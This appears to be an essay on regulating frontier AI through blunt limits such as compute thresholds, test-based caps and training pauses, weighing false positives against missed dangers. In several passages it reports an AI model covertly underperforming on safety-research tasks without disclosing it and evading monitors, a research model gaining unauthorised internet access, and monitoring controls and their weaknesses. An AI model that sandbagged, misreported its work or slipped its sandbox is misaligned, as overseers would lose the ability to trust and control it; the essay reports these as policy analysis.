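The nine-month rule is an unusually good blunt limit by the four tests. An auditor can check a date, and the limit moves forward automatically as models age. But companies might argue over when a model "finished" training if they kept adjusting it, and somebody would have to decide which uses count as AI research. The rule also assumes that nine months is long enough to find a model's flaws.

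The fourth option targets the danger directly, and Lifland and colleagues consider it the ideal. Their example is a ceiling of 1% existential risk per month, which would compound to about 11% a year. But nobody can yet estimate such risks well, and experts disagree so much about loss of control that one assessor could pass a company that another would shut down.

A draft bill from Anthropic has a similar weakness. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An official would have to forecast the harm before applying these thresholds, so they are less precise than they look.

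### The dispute over training compute

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", but reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. In their scheme, regulators use compute as a first filter to set aside the great majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and select a few for testing. The test results then determine which safeguards a developer needs. Other regulators work in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a large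 audience doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

They also say that, in general, cruder proxies should carry less burdensome and more provisional requirements. Casper and colleagues reason similarly that if a threshold only makes developers register with the government, the worst result is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, whereas a rule against deploying certain models would need a careful comparison of costs and benefits.

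Heim and Koessler's paper therefore can't support a compute cap in the way it supports a trigger. They would let a compute threshold impose precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, if the developer could drop them once tests showed the precautions were unnecessary. They make a limited exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few well-resourced companies.

Since 2024, three developments have strengthened Hooker's side.

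#### Reasoning at run time

Many models now improve their answers after training by spending more computation on each one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could then become as powerful as one above it. But a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual run-time computation might be unable to use most of it, because gains level off until researchers find ways to extend them.

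Counting run-time computation toward the threshold would be awkward because the total depends on how each customer uses the model. A developer could be under the limit when its model answers a simple question but over it when the model works on a hard one.

Heim and Koessler expected techniques applied after the main training run to improve models gradually, and thought them unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They also recommended counting only the main run, known as pre-training, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total computation. That advice is now outdated, because by August 2026 OpenAI was planning a frontier-scale run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards after pre-training. Heim and Koessler's count would omit that run, while the EU's would include it because the Act refers to the cumulative computation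 used for training.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs and gets similar abilities with much less computation. New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Distillation undermines a trigger more than it undermines a worldwide cap. Under a trigger, companies can keep building large models that others can copy. A cap that everyone obeyed would also limit the models available to copy, although it wouldn't remove those already in use. If only one country adopted the cap, its developers could still distil from foreign models.

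#### Cheaper training

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. This lets more capable models stay under a fixed limit, much as gaming the limit would, though Heim and Koessler don't regard it as gaming because it happens whether or not a threshold exists.

On balance, Hooker's objection to using a fixed compute number as a permanent cap is right, but compute is still the most practical first filter, as Heim and Koessler argue, because a regulator can use it before a model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also defends training compute as an easy but imperfect way to identify models that deserve attention. As dangerous models increasingly fall below the threshold, however, regulators will need other measures too, even if the threshold only triggers further review.

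### How a fixed threshold drifts

If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model with that capability that first took 9 × 10^25 operations would take 3 × 10^25 after one year and 10^25 after two. A fixed limit of 10^25 operations would then allow a capability that once required nine times the limit.

A regulator would have to cut the limit to a third of its level every year to keep out the same capabilities. The table shows what that would involve. The costs are calculated from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million to rent the chips for 10^25 operations, assuming that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as they report.

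| Years | Original compute needed for what a fixed 10^25 limit now admits | Limit that excludes the same capabilities | Cost of reaching the lowered limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | $7 million |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $400,000 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^23 | $23,000 |

The starting cost is a low estimate because it covers only the final training run, at a cheap rental price. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 model at tens of millions of euros. A higher starting figure would only delay the problem. After a few years, a cap that held capability constant would apply to university departments and small start-ups, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of them. A fixed cap would be easy to enforce but would permit the dangerous capability.

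Better run-time techniques further raise the capability that a fixed limit allows. If they improved by the equivalent of a tenfold increase in training compute during the same two years, the limit would allow systems as capable as those that originally took 9 × 10^26 operations to train.

Nobody knows the rate of decline precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months gives an eightfold drop over two years, close to the ninefold drop in the example. Over the same period, halving every 14 months gives about a threefold drop, and halving every 5 months gives about a 28-fold drop.

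Growth at the frontier affects a fixed threshold in the opposite way. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold set at the frontier will be a sixteenth of the largest run two years later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only a handful above 10^25.

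This has become a political dispute. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). In October, the technology investor David Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 in Anthropic's draft bill. He said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

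The same number can therefore be too high for one purpose and too low for another. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, which is how the Commission describes the EU threshold, regulators should raise it as the frontier advances. They should lower it as models need less training compute if the purpose is to keep a particular dangerous capability from spreading. They might also raise it because tests have shown that models of that size are safe, or because society has become better at defending itself. If a legislature doesn't write down the purpose, later officials can't tell whether to raise or lower the number.

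### Limits based on test results

Capability tests seem to avoid this drift, because they measure what a model can do however cheaply its developer trained it, but they have other weaknesses. Heim and Koessler point out that a failed test doesn't prove a capability is absent, since slightly rewording a question can change the answer a great deal. Companies can also choose favourable tests. And a model can't be tested until it exists, so a test-based cap can't stop a company from training a dangerous model by accident.

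The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected in June that a proposed federal framework relied on measurements that didn't exist. Experts had no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or AI assistance with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Under the framework, CAISI would have developed the methods later, together with the companies being measured.

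Heim and Koessler mentioned in 2024 that a deceptive model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported a related problem in GPT-6 Astra. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose its underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks and found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but couldn't identify the exact cause.

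If a law had capped the score on these tasks at 12%, the model would have passed under one description of the work and failed under the other. OpenAI's finding shows that a score can understate what a model can do without the developer intending or noticing it. Under a cap based on test scores, this kind of error produces false negatives, meaning dangerous systems that the rule allows. The finding concerns safety research, however, so it isn't evidence that the model hid dangerous abilities in a test designed to find them.

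Tests may also give too little warning. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden advance beforehand. If abilities improve in jumps, a model can score well below a limit and its successor far above it. A regulator could set the limit lower to leave a margin, but would need to estimate how large the jumps might be.

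Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods, but they advise against using it in regulation for now. Although it would correct the drift in principle, a regulator would have to choose a test for comparing models, and any weaknesses in that test would also affect the measure.

Tests and compute measurements fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. Measuring compute may catch a capable model that underperforms on a test, and a test may catch a capable model trained with little compute. A second measure serves the same purpose in bank regulation.

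### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. These pauses are the closest thing to a working limit on frontier training, and neither depended on model size.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this, its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other tasks involving Astra.

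OpenAI replaced the pause with a set of detailed controls:

- Programs written by models run in stronger isolation, and riskier work has less access to the internet.
- Automated monitors examine what a model does and, where available, its written reasoning. They aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.
- Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

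The last of these is a small, blunt limit inside a detailed system. Staff have a fixed time to show that the activity is safe, and if they don't, it stops. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Fortune notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that other research has found a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what it is doing, which is a known weakness of monitoring. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce that risk.

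The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, starting about a month after OpenAI announced these controls. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This time the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

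The second incident shows that the August controls were not enough to contain every model. It also suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to stop everything when the controls failed. Outsiders can't easily judge whether either pause was long enough, because OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to resume.

A limit one company sets for itself also doesn't bind its competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but a company that doubts its rivals will pause has a reason to keep its own pauses short.

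The pauses weaken one objection to legal limits, that nobody can stop frontier training once it has begun. OpenAI stopped twice and restarted, although it says the security work caused "great cost and delays". The pauses also support a different kind of trigger from the ones in current law, because they were set off by an incident or a capability finding. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's safety policy doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, unlike the separate document it wrote to comply with the law. A legislature could, for example, require a pause after a model escapes its test environment, however much computation its training used. But such a rule would take effect only after something had gone wrong, and the first escape might be catastrophic.

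### Ways to revise a limit

Since no proxy keeps its meaning for long, the method of revision matters about as much as the starting number.

Scheduled review is the mildest way to revise a limit. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Heim and Koessler thought officials should review a compute threshold at least every couple of months. If the cost of training falls by a factor of three each year, a limit drifts by that same factor between annual resets, but by only about 1.3 between quarterly ones.

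A legislature can avoid its own delays by delegating the power to change the number. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without a new law. This power doesn't guarantee that the number will be revised. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold in July 2025, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to a change, and in July the official text still gave 10^25. One benefit of delay is that companies can plan around a stable number.

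Indexing changes the limit automatically. Heim and Koessler suggest tying a threshold to the largest model yet trained, or setting it ten times lower. That would work for a trigger meant to follow the frontier, but it makes little sense for a cap. A cap set at the largest existing model would never move, and one set at a multiple of that model would rise with each new record. A cap meant to exclude a fixed capability would have to fall as reaching that capability took less compute, and how fast that will happen is very uncertain. With the range from Ho and colleagues, the right replacement for a cap of 10^25 after two years could be anywhere from about 3.6 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24.

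An expiry date forces legislators to decide again. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), for example, describes a federal law proposed in June 2026 by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that would override state AI laws for three years. Expiry suits a limit justified by ignorance, because we may learn more before the limit ends. But a deadlocked legislature would let a cap lapse even if the danger had grown. Training methods would also keep improving while the cap was in force. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a company could return to its old training budget and get results that would once have taken nine times as much computation, so the end of the cap might bring a sudden jump in capability.

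A cap can also serve as a backstop behind detailed rules. A regulator might use a compute trigger to decide which models need testing, let the results determine the safeguards, and set a much higher compute cap that applies however good the results are. The cap would limit the damage if the tests were wrong, much as a minimum capital requirement protects a bank whose risk models are too optimistic. Few systems would reach the cap at first, so it would restrict few harmless ones. It would need regular revision, because if training runs grow fourfold a year, they would reach a cap set at ten times today's largest run in about 20 months.

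Of these designs, the backstop best fits the evidence on proxies. Training compute is good enough for a first filter and probably for a high outer limit, but it is too crude to be the only test of whether a company may build a model. Premise 4 would support a strict and permanent compute cap only if compute were good enough to be that test.

### Signs that a limit is failing

The most obvious warning sign is a cluster of models just below the line. Under a trigger, a cluster suggests that developers are avoiding the extra duties, perhaps by splitting one training run into several or moving work to a stage that the rule doesn't count. Under a cap, some clustering is inevitable because companies that would have gone further have to stop there. A regulator should then check whether the models at the line keep getting more capable. If they do, the number is no longer a good measure of capability,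 even though everyone obeys the cap.

Exemptions can grow for good reasons or bad ones. If providers often succeed in showing that models above the EU's threshold pose no systemic risk, the threshold is probably too low. If a cap has exceptions for military work, medical research and companies that promise extra safeguards, the largest developers may soon all qualify for one. Regulators can track the growth of exemptions by publishing the share of frontier computing power that is exempt each year.

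Activity may also move abroad. Signs of this would include new data centres in countries without a limit, or companies that sell at home but train elsewhere. Lifland and colleagues argue that a US limit would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal. That could hold while American companies lead. If foreign models kept improving at the old rate after a US cap took effect, the argument would be wrong, and the cap would be shifting the danger beyond the regulator's authority.

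## Setting the threshold and counting false positives

Premise 5 is that society can tolerate false positives. Whether that is true depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. Any usable measure of danger will put some harmless models above the threshold and some dangerous ones below it, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

### Hit rates, false alarms and base rates

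Breast cancer screening illustrates both errors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers (its hit rate) and raised a false alarm for 1.5% of the women without cancer (its false-alarm rate). Doctors diagnosed the missed cancers later, between screenings. The base rate, the share of women who had cancer, works out to about 8 in 1,000.

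At these rates, screening 1,000 women would find about 6.4 cancers, miss 1.6 and flag 15 healthy women. Most of the flagged women would be healthy despite the low false-alarm rate, because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer.

For an AI limit, let h be the share of dangerous models it restricts, f the share of safe models it restricts, and p the share of all models that are dangerous. A miss (a false negative) costs M and a false positive costs C. The expected cost per model is

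p(1 − h)M + (1 − p)fC

Making the limit slightly stricter raises h by Δh and f by Δf. The change is worthwhile if the misses it prevents cost more than the false positives it adds, so if pΔhM is greater than (1 − p)ΔfC. Rearranging gives

Δh/Δf > (1 − p)C/(pM)

The left side compares the share of dangerous models that fall just below the limit with the share of safe models that do. It normally falls as the limit gets stricter, and the regulator should stop tightening the limit when the two sides are equal.

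For a single model with probability q of being dangerous, the rule is to restrict it when q is above C/(C + M). A regulator who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive should therefore restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. The 4.15% cut-off for bank leverage was also based on a weighting, in which both error rates mattered equally, and a different weighting would have moved it.

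### A thousand models

In an invented example, developers build 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. A blunt limit catches 85% of the dangerous ones and wrongly restricts 30% of the safe ones. A detailed rule catches 80% and wrongly restricts 10%.

| | Dangerous models missed | Safe models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 0 |
| Detailed rule | 4 | 98 |
| Blunt limit | 3 | 294 |
| Complete halt | 0 | 980 |

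The blunt limit prevents one more miss than the detailed rule but adds 196 false positives. It is therefore better only if a miss does more than 196 times as much harm as a false positive.

A high enough ratio also counts against the blunt limit. A complete halt would prevent the blunt limit's three remaining misses but add 686 false positives, or about 229 for each miss prevented. On these figures, the blunt limit is the best of the four options only if the ratio is between 196 and 229. If a catastrophe would be thousands of times worse than a lost product, the figures favor a complete halt over the blunt limit.

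The break-even ratio also depends heavily on the base rate. The ratio would rise from 196 to about 2,000 if only 2 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, and fall to 36 if 100 were. Experts who disagree about how many frontier models are dangerous will therefore disagree about the limit, even if they agree on the accuracy of both rules and the harm each error would cause.

Adding up misses can mislead when a single miss could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each missed model has a 50% chance of causing the same global disaster. Three misses give an 87.5% chance of disaster and four give 93.75%, so the blunt limit, which catches one more model, lowers the risk by only about 6 percentage points. If each miss has a 1% chance, catching one more lowers the risk by almost one percentage point, which is close to what simple addition gives. The reduction is largest, at about 11 points, when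 each miss has a 25% chance. Above that it shrinks, and if every miss were almost certain to cause the disaster, a rule that still let three models through would barely help.

### When doubt favours the blunt limit

The detailed rule's 80% hit rate might be wrong. Developers could train their models to pass the tests, or a model could underperform without anyone noticing, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research. If the hit rate is as low as 40%, the detailed rule would miss 12 dangerous models. The blunt limit would then prevent nine more misses for the same 196 extra false positives, and the break-even ratio would fall to about 22. In that worst case, the blunt limit is the best of the four options at any ratio between 22 and 229. Uncertainty about a complicated model can therefore favour a blunt rule, even if the complicated rule looks better on the central estimate.

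A regulator who thinks the low figure has a one-in-four chance of being right can use averages instead of planning for the worst case. The average hit rate would be 70%, the detailed rule would miss six models on average, and the break-even ratio would be about 65.

A fair comparison must also test the blunt limit in its own worst case. A compute cap becomes less accurate as training gets cheaper. If its hit rate might fall to 60%, the ratio rises from 22 to 49. If it might fall to 40%, both rules miss 12 models and the blunt limit has no advantage at any ratio.

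The example also changes two things at once, because the blunt limit is both simpler and stricter than the detailed rule. A regulator could tighten the detailed rule instead. If each rule gives every model a danger score, and the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, the detailed rule's error rates imply that a stricter threshold would catch 85% of dangerous models while restricting about 14% of safe ones. It would miss three dangerous models, as the blunt limit does, but produce about 136 false positives instead of 294. Anyone who compares a strict simple rule with a lax detailed one should check whether any advantage comes from the strictness.

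### What a false positive costs

Delayed benefits are the most obvious harm, and the mammography trial helps estimate their size. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. If a limit delayed this technology by a year in a programme that screens a million women, the central estimate is about 210 additional cancers appearing between screenings. The trial's margin of error runs from about 620 additional cancers to about 320 fewer, so even a good trial doesn't give a precise estimate. Delay would also mean more work for radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that AI support cut their reading workload by 44%.

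However, a frontier limit of 10^25 training operations would probably not have affected this trial, which enrolled its last patient in December 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the first model to exceed that level was GPT-4, released in March 2023. Opponents of a frontier cap therefore can't cite these cancers against it, although they could cite them against a law that restricted medical AI generally. The relevant loss is the benefit of products that need a model above the cap, minus whatever benefit a smaller model could provide instead.

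Lost safety research is harder to measure. For example, researchers limited to GPT-5.6 Sol could not have properly studied the covert underperformance that appeared in GPT-6 Astra. But a cap would also have prevented that problem. The loss is greatest if developers eventually build the more capable model anyway and then understand it less well.

A limit can also concentrate the market, depending on its design. If a law requires $5 million of testing, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of it on testing, while a company with $10 million spends half. A cap has no such fixed cost and might even help smaller companies catch up, since the leaders have to stop. But if the law lets companies keep existing models that exceed the cap, it protects those companies from new competitors for as long as the cap lasts.

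Finally, development may move to less careful developers. In the example, the blunt limit wrongly restricts 196 more models than the detailed rule and catches one more dangerous model. If more than one in 196 of those extra restrictions led someone elsewhere to build a dangerous model, the blunt limit would leave the world with more dangerous models than the detailed rule. It would then be the worse choice no matter how much more harmful a missed dangerous model is than a wrongful restriction. Nobody has measured that rate for AI, but half a percent is low enough that advocates of a national cap should have to address the risk.

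### How many developers a threshold covers

These costs apply mainly to caps, since a false positive under a trigger mostly means unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues propose process rules, and they note that leading developers had already promised to carry out the most burdensome ones, such as risk assessments. Suppose a false positive costs $1 million under a trigger and $1 billion under a cap. At the break-even ratio of 196, a miss would have to cost $196 million to justify the blunt trigger and $196 billion to justify the blunt cap.

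A trigger prevents harm only if something useful happens after a model crosses it. Suppose the regulator uses the blunt threshold to select models and applies the detailed rule only to those. If the errors of the two are independent, the combination restricts about 29 safe models and misses about 6 dangerous ones. Compared with applying the detailed rule to every model, this means 689 fewer models to test and 69 fewer false positives, but 2.4 more missed dangerous models.

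The available estimates mostly count models instead of developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations and two were above 10^26. In October 2025, WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* reported that few companies had publicly disclosed passing 10^26, the threshold in California's law, and expected more to do so within a year. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25, it thoroughly reviewed seven developers because they were known to have enough hardware (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance), and examined other organisations more briefly.

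The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* assumes that the largest training run of a year uses between 5% and 50% of all the computation spent on training released models. This also means that at most two developers could train a model that large if the share is 50%, and at most 20 if it is 5%.

A fixed threshold will cover more models over time. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. A regulator could study each of them. Because so few companies train at this scale, a frontier cap would produce few false positives, but each could cause large losses.

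### Error costs in drug approval

Drug regulators face the same choice between errors but have far better data. Rejecting an effective drug is a false positive in the sense used here, and approving an ineffective drug with harmful side effects is a miss. The usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, whatever disease it is meant to treat. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what chance the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should allow to minimise expected harm to patients. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

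An earlier version of the analysis, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method:

1. They measured the severity of each disease from US figures on deaths and disability, on a scale where death counts as 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
2. They set the harm from an ineffective drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient for every disease.
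3. They assumed that half of the drugs that reach a trial work.
4. For each disease, they chose the trial size and the approval threshold that together gave the lowest expected cost, including harm to patients during the trial and the cost of delay.

The threshold follows the same rule as an AI limit. If a drug has even odds of working before the trial, the regulator should approve it when the trial result is at least 0.07/severity times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. This minimum ratio is about 0.1 for pancreatic cancer and 1.4 for prostate cancer. Patients with pancreatic cancer have so much to gain that even fairly weak evidence justifies approval.

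The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, the evidence would need to be nine times as strong. For a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size, the threshold would fall from about 28% to about 9%, which is still well above 2.5%. Using a single figure for side effects is also crude, since some cancer drugs are much more toxic than others.

Other critics object to lower approval standards in general. Craven (2025), in *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval*, reports the view of Patricia Zettler and colleagues that weaker standards would deprive patients and doctors of the evidence they need to choose a treatment. This objection applies less to Montazerhodjat and Lo, whose trial for pancreatic cancer would still enrol more than 1,000 patients in each arm. But their model assumes that the supply of candidate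 drugs would stay the same. If approval became easier, companies might put forward weaker drugs, and the assumed odds would no longer hold.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks regulators are instead too reluctant to approve drugs because they want to protect their careers. Approving a harmful drug causes a scandal, while wrongly withholding a good one is "usually a media non-event". An AI regulator might have the same bias, although AI companies complain about limits more loudly than patients complain about drugs they never received. The FDA has not moved far towards thresholds based on the harm from each kind of error. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that the first design method in the agency's new guidance still calibrates a trial to the conventional error rate.

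The analysis counts against using one strict threshold for all AI systems. The uniform 2.5% is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, and a uniform compute cap could likewise be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. The method can also start with a threshold and work out when it would be optimal. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that a standard trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be optimal only for a mild disease, with a severity of about 0.02 and some 17,500 patients. Legislators could use the same approach to find the cost ratio implied by a proposed AI limit. But patients who take a risky drug usually accept the danger for themselves, while a dangerous AI system could harm people who never agreed to use it.

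### How often precaution turns out to be mistaken

Critics of precaution often say that it produces many false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics had described as excessive regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if the suspected risk had actually been regulated and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that it didn't exist.

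| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Regulation traded one risk for another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were a US decision to plant extra corn against a blight in 1971, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu, and the FDA's reluctance to permit food irradiation.

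Hansen and Tickner's figure of 4 in 88 can't establish their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between", because it isn't a false-alarm rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many harmless activities regulators considered and what share of them they restricted. The chapter started from complaints, so it shows how many complaints were justified. Even that number is uncertain, because 32 cases are unresolved. If all 32 proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the total would be 36 out of 88, or 41%.

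*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised the journal article behind the chapter, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox says the article's criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values or ambiguous statistical associations as causal. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are rare.

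The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, adds in a piece on Cambridge Network that the definition leaves out alarms that never led to regulation. It points to children who caught dangerous diseases because their parents feared the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The chapter lists the vaccine as an unregulated alarm and reports that large studies found no link to autism, so the group is wrong to say that the chapter treats the vaccine's safety as unresolved. But the group is right that a false alarm can do harm even if it never leads to regulation. A government that publicly called a harmless AI system dangerous might put people off using it.

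The swine flu campaign is the most useful case for judging a costly precaution. In early 1976, a soldier died after catching a new strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the campaign over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The epidemic never came, and the government later paid $83 million in compensation. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time. A reasonable threshold can produce a false positive, so a single one doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong.

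### Whether a pause can be undone

Advocates of limits often argue that a catastrophe is irreversible, while a government can lift a mistaken pause. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, formalized this idea. If one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, the reversible choice has additional value, often called option value, because it lets people use that information. Arrow and Fisher's example was development that would permanently destroy a natural area. A planner who compares only average costs and benefits, and ignores the chance to learn, will develop too much.

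Suppose a new AI system has an 80% chance of being safe and worth 100 units, and a 20% chance of causing a permanent loss of 300. Building it now has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20. If developers wait a year, a safe system is worth only 90, but research during that year might reveal whether the system is dangerous. If the research is certain to reveal this, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, more than building now. If the research reveals nothing, waiting is worth 72 − 60 = 12, and building now is better.

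Waiting is worth 12 + 60L, where L is the chance that the year's research exposes a dangerous system. It beats building now when L is above about 13%. The case for a pause therefore depends on what people will learn during it, and the risk of irreversible harm alone does not justify one.

Three complications can weaken the argument:

- Limits can be hard to repeal. If L is 30%, waiting is worth 30 units, provided the government lifts the pause on time. If there is more than a one-in-three chance that it never does, building now is better. The FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and didn't allow the irradiation of spices until 1983. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, but this false positive from their own list lasted many years.
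- Delay has permanent costs too. A patient who dies during a pause doesn't recover when the government lifts it. The example includes this loss in the 10 units that a safe system loses by arriving late, and a larger figure would make waiting less attractive.
- AI might reduce other dangers. Suppose a safe system would also lower the chance of a different 300-unit disaster during the year. With L at 30%, waiting is ahead by 10 units, and a reduction of just over 4 percentage points would cancel that lead.

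Waiting may also produce no new information if nobody builds anything. In Arrow and Fisher's model, people learn even if they leave the land undeveloped. But much of what researchers know about AI comes from studying new models, so a complete halt could slow the learning that is supposed to justify it. A pause on release that still allowed research in secure facilities would preserve more of the option value, although it wouldn't prevent an accident during the research.

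A much larger catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting but makes the wait harder to end. If the loss were 3,000 units instead of 300, building now would have a strongly negative expected value. Even after a year without bad news, building would be worthwhile only if the research would have exposed at least 88% of dangerous systems. Time alone won't end the pause, so a regulator who expects a loss this large should say in advance what evidence would end it.

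In the swine flu case, one adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought distributing it would take too long once people were falling ill. Similarly, letting AI development continue while preparing an emergency halt makes sense only if the halt would work faster than the danger spreads.

### Opposite bans

A worst-case rule that ignores the harm done by false positives can justify either banning something or requiring it. In the late 1970s, US officials considered banning nitrites in cured meat because they can form chemicals that cause cancer. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. Such a rule would lead officials to ban nitrites if they looked only at the cancer risk, but to require them if they looked only at the botulism risk.

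The US Department of Agriculture chose a third option in 1978, requiring less nitrite in bacon and an additive that blocks the reaction that forms cancer-causing chemicals. Within a year after the department began monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of those chemicals and still protected against botulism.

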